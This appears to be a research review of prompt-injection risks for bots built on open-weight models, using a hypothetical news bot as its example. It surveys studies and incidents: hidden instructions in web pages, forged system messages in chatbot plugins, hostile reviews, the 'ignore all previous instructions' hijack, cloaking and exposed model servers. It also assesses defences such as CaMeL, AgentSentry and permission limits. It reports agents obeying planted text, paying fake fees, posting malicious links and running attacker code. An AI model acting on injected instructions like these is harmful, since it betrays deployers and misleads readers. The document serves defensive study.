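The researchers think that code and page structure give a model clues that an instruction is hidden, and that plain text lacks these clues. The snapshot result supports this, since few of those runs failed. The low rates for HTML code and full responses are less reassuring, because many of those inputs were too long for the model.

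The news bot uses plain text, the most dangerous of the four forms. On plain text, models with up to 8 billion parameters followed hostile instructions 8% of the time. The rates for medium, large and closed models were all between 2.4% and 3.4%, so a deployer would have reduced the risk more by avoiding very small models than by avoiding open ones. In six runs, a model pointed out the hostile instruction but then followed it.

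These rates may understate the danger of text that reaches a bot. Conversion to plain text removes headers and code comments, so in some of the plain-text runs the model may never have received the instruction. The models had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have acted on what it read.

Zscaler gave its test agent tools, including one for payments with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid for the fake licence key: two open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision) and two closed ones (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The request for payment also appears in the page's visible text, so the models may have fallen for an ordinary scam rather than followed the hidden instructions.

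In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when it could also see the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when its other sources did not include the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake site was its only source. These results come from Zscaler's own agent, and Zscaler names no victim, though it calls them "measurable real-world impact".

### Did anyone find machine-optimised text?

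None of these studies reports finding text that a program had optimised against a model, such as the gibberish strings that GCG produces. The examples they publish are instructions that a person could have written.

Two findings come close to text tuned against a model. Google shows an elaborate promotional prompt that was "seemingly generated by an automated SEO suite" (software for raising a site's search ranking), but nothing suggests that anyone tuned it against a model. Unit 42 classes 1.8% of its jailbreak methods as "garbled text", which is odd punctuation and broken phrases that help an instruction slip past filters.

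This absence is weak evidence that nobody uses optimised text, because the searches were likely to miss it. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Sewani all started by searching for readable stock phrases, so they would find a GCG string only if the attacker had put such a phrase beside it. Khodayari and colleagues considered measuring how improbable the text on each page is, which could reveal gibberish, but decided this would take too much computation for a billion pages. Many of the phrases they searched for are overrides, which partly explains their finding that 99% of the instructions try to override the model's task.

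A reviewer might not recognise optimised text even when a scan matched it. Programs that use a language model to rewrite failed attacks produce ordinary sentences, so a reviewer would have no reason to think a machine had refined them. These scans would also miss altered images, because they covered only text.

The scans also miss the places where someone would attack the news bot. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers, which excludes most social media, and Google is leaving social media for a separate study. The 220 instructions from users that the academic team found in Common Crawl are therefore little evidence of what appears in replies under a news group's posts. A monthly archive can also miss a comment that stays up for only an hour.

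Site owners can also use cloaking to keep an instruction out of a scan. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, looked for cloaking by fetching each page twice almost simultaneously, once as an ordinary browser and once under the name of an AI agent. They used repeated browser visits to measure how much each page changes by itself. When they used the name under which ChatGPT fetches pages for users, 74% of the 10,000 most popular sites sent the same page as they sent the browser, 5% sent a different one and 21% refused access. The different pages include harmless variants, such as versions for software that can't run scripts.

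The researchers rarely found text written only for agents, although they cite reports from 2026 of a defamatory biography and sponsored copy that sites served only to AI systems. Their method works best on sites that decide what to serve from the name a visitor declares. They could not send requests from the AI companies' network addresses, so they checked what such a visitor receives with a much smaller test, using a real Claude fetcher on 326 pages. An attacker who recognises a particular news bot by its address could serve it a hostile page that neither this method nor Common Crawl would receive.

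## What has been observed in deployed bots

Most of the evidence on whether deployed bots obey planted instructions comes from researchers who tested other people's products, because attackers seldom publish their results. In a few cases, members of the public hijacked the bots.

### Chatbots on small websites

The largest study, *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), covers customer service chatbots. It examined 17 plugins that let a site owner connect a language model to a chat window without writing code. In Common Crawl, it found 10,417 sites with one of these plugins in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The owners include local governments, universities and airports. When the team visited 200 of the sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered. A common fault on the others was that the owner had used up their OpenAI quota.

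The plugins connect to rented closed models, so the study does not measure the risk of open weights. But its main findings concern the software around the model, and anyone who downloads a model needs similar software.

A language model keeps nothing between messages, so a program has to send it the whole conversation every time. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, relied on the visitor's browser to supply the conversation and did not check it for changes. A visitor could therefore edit it and invent earlier replies by the chatbot. In seven of the eight plugins, they could also add a system message, which has the same rank as the deployer's instructions. Training a model to obey the deployer over the user doesn't prevent this, because the forged message is labeled as the deployer's.

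Kaya and colleagues tried to get chatbots to reveal their system prompts on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. Their only change to the sites was to add log entries. Simply asking worked on 1% of sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. In total, 219 chatbots revealed their prompts. The researchers had no original prompts to compare with, so they read each reply and judged whether it looked like a real system prompt.

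About three quarters of the prompts were slight variations on published templates. An attacker can guess a system prompt much more easily if the deployer started from a template, and this is true of open-weight bots too. Nobody has checked whether people who host their own models use templates as often as these site owners do.

### Customer reviews with the rank of instructions

Fifteen of the plugins also copy text from the owner's site so that the chatbot can answer questions about it. They take all the visible text, including reviews and comments by strangers. Plugins should pass this text to the model as tool output, the lowest-ranked type of message, but only one did. Seven inserted it as a system message, four as the chatbot's own words and three as a user message.

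To see whether real shops were exposed, the team randomly picked 100 shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews, and 13 had a chatbot that could repeat details from them. A hostile review on one of those 13 sites would probably have reached the model. The team did not post any, so the 13% measures exposure, not successful attacks. The true exposure rate is probably higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers.

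The attack was tested on a simulated shop for water bottles, using 11 closed models. A hostile review contained instructions for the chatbot to search for a competitor's bottles and show the results to the customer. When the software appended the review to the system prompt, the attack worked in about 40% of runs. When the software labelled the review as tool output, it worked in 13%. A stricter system prompt lowered these rates to about 35% and 6%.

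For some models, the label almost entirely determined whether they obeyed the review. OpenAI's o4-mini obeyed it in all ten runs when it was part of the system prompt and in none when it was tool output. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed it in nine runs and one run, respectively. Ten runs is a small sample, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The model and the hostile text stayed the same, so the plugin was at fault in these cases.

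The plugins account for only part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed the instructions in the review in half of the runs when the software labelled the review correctly. In another test, an ordinary visitor tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a company-wide chat channel. All three Gemini models posted it every time, while OpenAI's models almost never did. Stricter system prompts left the average across all the models at about 37%. These prompts told the chatbot to stick to its role, which worked well against requests to write code but did not stop it from misusing a tool it was supposed to use.

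Kaya and colleagues reported the forged conversations to the plugin makers in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the record of each conversation to its own server. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' set-ups depend on editing messages, and its plugin now only logs a warning. Neither maker has fixed the problem with reviews. Site owners would have trouble noticing an attack through reviews, because 13 of the 15 plugins don't show the copied text in their logs.

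The study also found a possible sign of real abuse. After the disclosure, the most popular plugin's standard prompts began to forbid programming tasks. The researchers think the change was made because site owners had complained about misuse, presumably by strangers who wanted free help with code.

### Hijacking a bot to expose it

The best-known early hijack of a public bot was a prank on Twitter in September 2022. Users found that they could give orders to a bot run by remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3, a closed model, to answer posts about remote work. People replied with instructions to ignore its task, and it posted absurd statements under the company's name, including a claim of responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

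Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) argue in *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS* that overriding a bot's instructions can also serve the public. Someone who suspects that an account spreading war propaganda is a language model can reply with an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and a harmless request, such as one for a recipe. If the account posts a recipe, everyone reading the thread can see that it is a bot. If a person runs the account, the reply will puzzle them but do little harm. Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking and describe it as a form of peace building. Strictly, it is prompt injection, because a recipe is not something the model's developer forbids it to provide.

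The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it has no sample of accounts or success rate. Its only example is a widely shared screenshot, which the paper marks as unverified, of an account with a Russian flag answering such a request with a cupcake recipe.

The test is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that half of the suspected accounts are bots, that a bot complies one time in ten, and that a person plays along for a joke one time in fifty. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. By Bayes' rule, an account that posts the recipe is a bot with probability

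(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

An account that ignores the request still has a 0.48 probability of being a bot, barely less than before the test. If bots instead complied 90% of the time, that probability would fall to 0.09. The value of a failed attempt as evidence therefore depends on how often bots comply, which nobody has measured on real political accounts. Day and colleagues acknowledge that a bot that resists may look more authentic.

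Training an open-weight model to resist strangers' instructions would protect the news bot, but it would also protect a propaganda account that runs the same model. The developer can't protect only the news bot, because both can download the file. This doesn't seem a good reason to leave models vulnerable, because social networks have other evidence about who runs an account, while the news group has few other ways to protect itself from a hostile reply.

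Researchers can seldom tell which models political bots run. Day and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on five influence operations, two of them Russian, that had used its models. OpenAI would have no usage records for an operation that ran on downloaded weights, so closed models are overrepresented among the known cases.

### Cloud, local and closed

Some people run a model on their own machine because they expect it to be safer. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes attacks meant to test that idea on two products. Brave makes a web browser with an AI assistant and has an interest in showing that it takes such attacks seriously, but the makers of both products confirmed its findings.

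The first product, Mozilla's Tabstack, is a cloud service that lets AI agents browse the web. Brave's researchers asked it to summarise a page on which they had hidden instructions. The agent instead went to a second page that the researchers controlled, typed the conversation into a form and submitted it. Tabstack has a setting that limits what an agent may do, but it is off unless the customer fills it in. Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026 and verified a fix on 1 June.

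Cotypist, the second product, runs entirely on the user's Mac and suggests the next words as they type. Instructions in a local document made it suggest false text and display login details. The harm was smaller because Cotypist cannot act by itself and the user has to press a key to accept each suggestion. Its makers confirmed the problem a day after learning of it.

Brave concludes that where a model runs changes the form of the risk but does not remove it, since trusted and untrusted text share one input in either place. Its two demonstrations support this by showing the flaw in both places, but they are not enough to compare the risk between them. Brave gives no success rates and names neither product's model. It also says that local models are at higher risk because they are usually less capable. That is plausible for very small models, but the demonstrations don't test it.

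Where a model runs is also separate from whether its weights are open, since Tabstack may run an open-weight model in the cloud. Tabstack and Cotypist differed in what each could do after its model had been deceived. The news bot is more like Tabstack in this respect, even if it runs on a computer in the group's own office, because no one has to press a key before it posts.

Web pages can also hijack agents that use closed models. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's Claude Code, using the closed model Opus 5, to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. The agent was in a mode that approves actions without asking the user, and Rehberger describes the sample as small.

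Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison at first treated it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had not followed any instruction from the site. The attacker had set up the agent's environment so that the agent's own sensible-looking steps led to the harm. Training a model to ignore instructions in data would therefore not address this attack. In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode's safety check blocked the attempt.

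Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. Mozilla fixed Tabstack for every customer within three weeks, but a central fix like this requires the developer to agree that there is a problem. If the developer doesn't agree, customers of a closed service can't fix it themselves.

### Model servers open to strangers

Internet scans give some idea of what people run when they host their own models. Most of the scans look for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But it has no login, so if its owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use it.

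Four scans found widely different numbers of exposed language-model servers. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the index of FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Its headline total of 320,102 services covers 15 programs, including general tools such as Jupyter notebooks, and about half of it is Ollama. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the company Censys recorded Ollama servers over 293 days. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a count from a continuous scan, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a count from a scan the security company Rapid7 made on a single day.

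| What the scan counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|
| Entries in FOFA's index, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Servers seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Servers seen more than 100 times in the same period | About 23,000 |
| Servers that required no login, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Open servers on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

This table is not evidence of a steep decline. A third of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan appeared only once, and a count over many months will always exceed a count on one day. Exposure of AI systems in general seems to be growing. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63% more AI-related infrastructure on the open internet than nine months earlier, though that figure covers much more than model servers.

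None of these figures is a count of bots. A news bot whose server accepts no outside connections would not appear in any scan, and many of the servers that do appear probably belong to hobbyists. SentinelLABS found that 48% of servers advertised support for tool calls, and describes them as "configured for action". That overstates the finding, because Ollama's tool-support label only means that the model can write a tool call, not that anyone has connected a tool.

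In the scans, the most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order. Nearly half of all servers had a model in the same 4-bit format. The largest size group was models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers. Many of the laboratory attacks used models of roughly this size, so their results may apply better to the models on these servers than to the newest large models.

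SentinelLABS calls this a monoculture and warns that an attack tuned to the dominant set-ups could affect many servers at once. The warning is reasonable for servers that run the same model. But a Llama model and a Qwen model in the same format share only the method of rounding their weights, and text optimised to attack one model family seldom works on another. A flaw in the program that reads the format would endanger all of these servers more than hostile text would.

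An attacker who finds the news group's server open doesn't need to plant text on the web. They can send it prompts directly, add or copy models, and list the models it holds to learn which to rehearse on. Rapid7 found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied (54.8%). On 3,091 servers, the list of models included odd marker names, some containing the server's own address, apparently left by automated scanners. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address instead of a known catalogue. Rapid7's evidence consists of model names, which don't show what the strangers wanted.

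*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests checked what the servers offered, for example by asking for a list of models, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to write anything. Most of the visitors seem to have been looking for servers they could use, and there is no sign in these figures that any of them wanted to hijack a particular bot.

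A web page can sometimes reach a model server that is not open to the internet. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. On Windows machines that use Ollama, the model server accepts commands without a login. An attacker's page, open in the user's browser, could exploit this through DNS rebinding. The page's address first points to the attacker's server and then to the user's own machine, so the browser treats the model server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page send it commands. The page could then plant instructions that stay with the model. The model never has to read the page, so resistance to prompt injection would not prevent the attack. There is no known attack that used this flaw.

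OpenClaw agents also post on Moltbook, a forum where they read and answer one another. A hijack that spreads from bot to bot, like the one Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, could spread easily there. But OpenClaw's users choose their own model, either a closed one reached through a service or an open-weight one on their own machine. An incident on Moltbook would therefore be evidence about open-weight models only if somebody established which models the affected agents used.

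### Whether attackers have used the weights

None of these studies and reports describes a hostile incident in which someone optimised text or images against open weights and then used the result on a deployed bot. SentinelLABS warns of such attacks but reports none. In the closest case, the LeChat demonstration, researchers did this to a real product in their own test conversations.

The simplest explanation is that attackers have not needed a search program, because ordinary sentences can work quickly. Forged messages in plain English worked on more than half of the live chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tried, and the pranksters who took over the remoteli.io bot wrote their replies by hand.

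Such an incident could also go unrecognised, because attackers rehearse in private and the finished text may look handwritten. The bot's owner may not have kept the hostile text, since most of the plugins do not save it. Even when a hijack becomes public, the model is often not named, as with Brave's two products and the account that posted the cupcake recipe.

Researchers' choice of targets also distorts the record. Kaya and colleagues ran their live tests on the most popular plugin partly because its maker invites security research and pays for reports. Large companies' products attract testers for the same reason, and most of these products run closed models. A small organisation running a downloaded model as a social media bot offers no reward and may have nobody to receive a report. The lack of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that such bots are safe, although it suggests that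 a deployer will meet handwritten attacks long before optimised ones.

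## Tests of what a deployer can do

Some defences make a hostile page less likely to deceive the model. Others limit what the software around the model will carry out, which keeps the damage small when a page succeeds. Test results for the first kind of defence mean little unless the attacker adapted the attack to it.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on 60 tasks such as shopping, managing code and everyday errands. Each task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Hostile text appears only where an outsider could put it, for example in an advertising banner. The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

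| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | Screens text | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Screens text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
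| PromptGuard2 | Screens text | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Disables tools that the request does not seem to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
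| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and tracks data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack used the same standard text, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often than the last column shows. Several of the lowest attack rates also come from defences that stopped the agent from doing much.

### Choosing a more resistant model

A deployer can switch models without adding security software, but a low attack success rate does not necessarily show that a model resists attacks. Without defences, the standard attack in *AgentDyn* succeeded in 11.9% of cases on both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Claude completed 60% of its ordinary tasks and Llama only 10%, so Llama may often have lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted. A deployer should compare models on both attack success and task completion.

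A persistent attacker can get past even a very resistant model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive attack in coding tasks. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

How often an injection succeeds depends on the task as well as the model. Narisetty and colleagues ran an undefended Qwen2.5-7B on their own server and attacked it in three simulated settings. It obeyed the injection in 58% of cases in a messaging application and 19% in a bank, but never in an office setting, where many tasks only involved reading. In one trace, a user asked about the day's appointments, and the model answered without following the hostile instructions in a calendar entry it had read. The researchers suggest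 that small models tend to keep answering the question when the task is only to read, but can carry out an injected action alongside one the user requested. If so, the news bot would be safer with the model only writing the summary and ordinary code posting it.

### Training against an attacker that learns

A deployer of an open-weight model can train it further, but training on ready-made attacks, as StruQ and SecAlign do, leaves it weak against attackers who adapt. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an attacker alongside the agent. The agent was an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters that fills in web forms. Another model simulated the websites by predicting which page would appear after each click.

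In the first stage of training, which had no attacks, a third model invented tasks and earned the most reward for those the agent completed about half the time. In the next stage, an attacking model proposed an instruction and the step at which to plant it. The software replayed runs that had succeeded and inserted the instruction at that step. If the instruction caused three of four such runs to fail, the attacker earned a reward of 0.75, minus a penalty for repeating itself. The agent then trained on the new attacks, older attacks and clean tasks.

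The table shows the share of 150 tasks completed.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from the training | Kimi-K3 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| After the stage without attacks | 79.3% | 54.3% | Not tested |
| After both stages | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without this training | 78.2% | 57.0% | Not tested |

Kimi-K3, a much stronger model, was not used in the training. It observed each page and chose when to attack, but did not adapt to the trained agent from one task to the next. The reported gain of 33.6% against it is relative and amounts to 7.7 percentage points. The trained agent still failed more than two thirds of the tasks that Kimi-K3 attacked.

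About two thirds of the gain against the training attackers came from the earlier training stage, before the agent had seen any attacks. Training on attacks alone also worked, bringing an agent to 57.0%. But the untrained 9-billion-parameter model did about as well, so a deployer with enough memory could probably get the same protection more cheaply by running a larger model.

These results measure whether the agent finished its task, not whether the attacker got what they wanted. A news bot that refused to summarise a hostile page would count as a failure, even though it published nothing false. All the attacks took place in the simulator, and another model judged the outcome. One round of the stage without attacks occupied two graphics cards for almost 21 hours. The whole procedure has six rounds, and the team did not measure its total computing time.

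Some evidence suggests that the approach works better with more resources. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that as OpenAI trained its defending models against an attacker that was also learning, they became almost steadily more resistant to direct injections outside their training set. A small news group couldn't repeat that work, but it would benefit if OpenAI released weights trained this way.

### Filters that screen pages

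In *AgentDyn*, the ProtectAI and PIGuard filters blocked almost everything because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ProtectAI's filter on the simpler tasks of AgentDojo and found that it interfered with 61 to 65% of the harmless ones. News pages often contain instructions to subscribe or accept cookies, so such filters could also block harmless pages that the news bot needs to read.

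PromptGuard2 let most harmless text through but also missed many attacks. When it detected one, the software discarded the whole tool output, including what the agent needed. Someone could therefore keep a council report out of the news bot's feed by posting an obvious attack in a comment beneath it.

Even a false alarm rate of 5% is a problem. If the news bot reads 200 harmless pages a day, the filter stops ten of them. At the density of planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, that is about 6,000 false alarms for each genuine one, though the ratio would be lower if somebody were targeting the bot.

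An attacker can practice attacks on a downloadable filter, just as on a downloadable model. PromptGuard's parameters, for example, are published, and Jia and colleagues obtained them for their tests. A hosted filter can hide the confidence score that Nasr and colleagues used to guide their search, but an attacker with a private copy always sees it.

A deployer who hosts the model can also detect injections by reading its activations. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a probe that does this in one layer of Qwen3-4B and adds almost no computation. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught every plain injection, while ProtectAI's text filter caught 62.5%. The researchers then used GCG, with full access to the model and the probe, to find text that evaded the probe. Against this text, the probe caught only 48%, while the text filter still caught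 60%. Using both would therefore make the attacker's search harder. The deployer can also keep the probe private even when the model is public, though an attacker could train a similar probe, and text that evades it might also evade the original.

### Replaying an action to find its source

AgentSentry, the defence that Zhang and colleagues built, tries to work out whether an action came from the user's request or from the page. It does not need the weights, so it also works with a rented model. When a tool has returned some text and the model proposes an action, the software holds the action back and takes these steps:

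1. It replaces the user's request with a question: does this text try to direct the agent, and if so, which passages do so and what action do they call for?
2. It deletes the passages that the model quotes in its answer.
3. It repeats both the question and the user's original request with the cleaned text, without carrying out any action.
4. If the proposed action disappears, and so does the action that the hostile passages called for, the software discards the proposal and continues from the cleaned text.

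The main score is

*S* = P(same action | request, original text) − P(same action | request, cleaned text)

With one deterministic run of each version, *S* is 1 if the action disappears and 0 if it remains. The software also compares results over three steps to catch influence that builds up slowly.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, standard attacks succeeded 26 to 39% of the time against three undefended models. With the AgentSentry defense, none of the 949 attacks per model succeeded, so the true rate for such attacks is probably below 0.4%. AgentSentry interfered with only 2 to 5% of harmless tasks. The attacks were not adapted to get around AgentSentry, however. In a separate test with longer tasks, where hostile text was stored in memory or took effect many steps later, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

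The team also wrote 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own methods. Nineteen worked without the defence, and two still worked with it. Both supplied a false recipient as if it were ordinary data, so the defence had no instruction to delete. With only 19 cases, the attacks' true success rate against the defence could be as high as a third. The team was also testing its own defence, and nobody appears to have run an automated search against it with hundreds of tries per task, as Nasr and colleagues did against other defences.

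AgentSentry raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Those increases would be acceptable for the news bot, but the comparison would be less informative because the software treats two actions as the same only if all their details match, and removing almost any sentence from a page can change the wording of a sixty-word post. The result would therefore depend heavily on the answer to the question in step 1, which comes from a model that is reading the hostile text.

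### Fixing the plan before reading the page

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that hostile text can manipulate the model that reads it. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in the older design. If a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder, a hostile email cannot change that plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

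CaMeL adds labels that record where each piece of data came from. In the news bot, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the deployer's request to summarise a linked page and post the summary. It sees neither the reader's reply nor the page.
2. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the page, get a summary from the quarantined model, and post the result.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels the fetched page as untrusted.
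4. The quarantined model writes the summary. The interpreter labels the summary untrusted too, because it came from the page.
5. Before posting, the interpreter compares the label with the deployer's rules. It then posts the summary, refuses, or asks a person.

In Bob's case, a rule could allow emails only to known addresses, so the system would refuse to email the attacker's address or ask the user first. A hijacked quarantined model can return any text but can't add a step to the program.

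Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results from the original paper. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. This result is stronger than a low attack success rate against a filter, because it follows from the design and doesn't depend on which attacks were tested. However, the design prevents only some kinds of harm.

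CaMeL completed none of the *AgentDyn* tasks on any of four models, because it had to write the whole program in advance and every task required a change of plan. Only 6 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks require such a change. The news bot follows the same three steps every time, so the AgentDojo result is a better guide to how much usefulness it would likely lose with CaMeL.

The labels help the news bot less than they help an assistant that sends email. Every summary comes from an untrusted page, so a rule against posting untrusted text would block every post. Without the rule, a hostile page can still put a false claim in a post. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes misleading summaries from the system's scope. The paper describes two ways private information could leak through the program's behaviour, such as through an error the attacker triggers. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules.

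Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because what will appear on the screen can't be known in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that writes branches for many possible screens. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add actions to the plan, but a fake cookie notice inside an advert could still send the agent down a branch that led to a malicious site.

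Two later designs address weaknesses like this. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives each branch a list of permitted tools and destinations that web page content cannot add to. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels on data that an agent stores between tasks, which would matter if the news bot had a memory.

### Permission limits and simpler designs

A deployer can also leave the agent unchanged and check each tool call before it runs. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such system, Progent, with Qwen2.5-7B. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried an adaptive attack on Progent's weakest part, a language model that can widen the agent's permissions during a task. The attack presented the hostile action as a harmless step that had already been approved. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, possibly because the agent was also less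 likely to act on the milder wording.

That result comes from one handwritten attack on one small model, and the researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this type. They disclose both limits. The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls. Fixed permissions written by a person would avoid those extra calls and leave no language model in the defence for an attacker to manipulate.

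*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for agents with narrow jobs. They apply the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | What a news bot could do | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Answer each reply with one of several prewritten posts | Get the wrong prewritten post |
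| Plan, then execute | Decide to fetch, summarise and post before reading the page | Influence the text of the post |
| Map-reduce | Have a model without tools give each page a topic from a fixed list | Get their own page filed under the wrong topic |
| Dual model | Let the planner handle the summary without seeing its contents | Influence the summary |
| Code, then execute | Write the plan as a program, as CaMeL does | Influence the summary |
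| Context minimisation | Delete the reader's reply before the model writes the summary | Put hostile text in the page instead |

The patterns protect best when the model's output is narrow. The action selector and map-reduce versions of the bot would be very hard to abuse, but they would no longer write summaries, which is the bot's purpose.

Meta's simpler "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The news bot has to read strangers' text and publish posts, so it should have no access to private data. The rule is meant to prevent the worst outcomes, but a bot that follows it can still publish a false story.

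### The news bot with limits in place

GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs a public example of such limits. Its Agentic Workflows let AI agents work on code. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the design assumes that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. By default, the agent holds no secrets, has read-only tools and can contact only approved addresses, as GitHub describes. A separate program with narrow permissions checks the agent's proposed changes and applies them. The news group could make similar changes:

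- It moves the account token to a separate posting program. Leaving the token out of the prompt is not enough if the model can run commands, because, as InfoQ (2026) explains, an agent may be able to read settings and files on a shared machine. If the social network allows it, the token should permit new posts only, with no deletions or private messages.
- The posting program removes any link the model writes and adds the address of the page the bot fetched. An attacker can then promote only the page they got the bot to read.
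- The fetching program opens only the link in the reader's reply, and limits the size of the page and the time it spends. The model can't request another page, which closes the route for sending data out in a web address.
- New posts wait in a queue until an editor approves them.

Separation alone does not ensure human review. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some outputs can be published automatically, depending on the settings. In the 2023 post that proposed the two-model design, Willison called human approval the best defence then available for risky actions. At two minutes per post, reviewing 200 posts a day would take an editor 6 hours and 40 minutes, and the news bot would no longer run unattended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. The group could hold for approval only posts that name a person or a company, which would catch the false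 story about a local firm but miss other falsehoods.

With these limits, a hostile page cannot steal the token, delete posts, send the bot to another site or add a link to somewhere else. It can still make the bot reveal its system prompt in a post, so the prompt should contain nothing secret. It can also make the bot post instructions to any other bots that read the account's posts. An editor may notice either kind of post.

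False content is the hardest problem. If a page contains an invented story but no instructions, even a model that follows its operator's instructions perfectly will summarise the story faithfully, and an editor who compares the summary with the page will find that they match. A hijacked bot can also leave out an important fact, which is easy to miss without reading the whole page. Restricting the bot to sites the group trusts would help, but comments and adverts on those sites may still carry hostile text. Naming the source in every post at least tells readers whose claim it is.

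### Replacing the weights

When a developer corrects a hosted model centrally, users may get a changed model without warning. Hashmi and colleagues note that the hosted version of Kimi-K3 they used may change, which would make their test hard to repeat. Likewise, a news group's test results for a rented model may not apply to next month's version.

For a self-hosting group, a correction takes more work:

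1. Somebody has to learn that a corrected version exists and download it from the developer.
2. They check the new tokenizer and chat template, since a mistake there can let web pages forge role markers.
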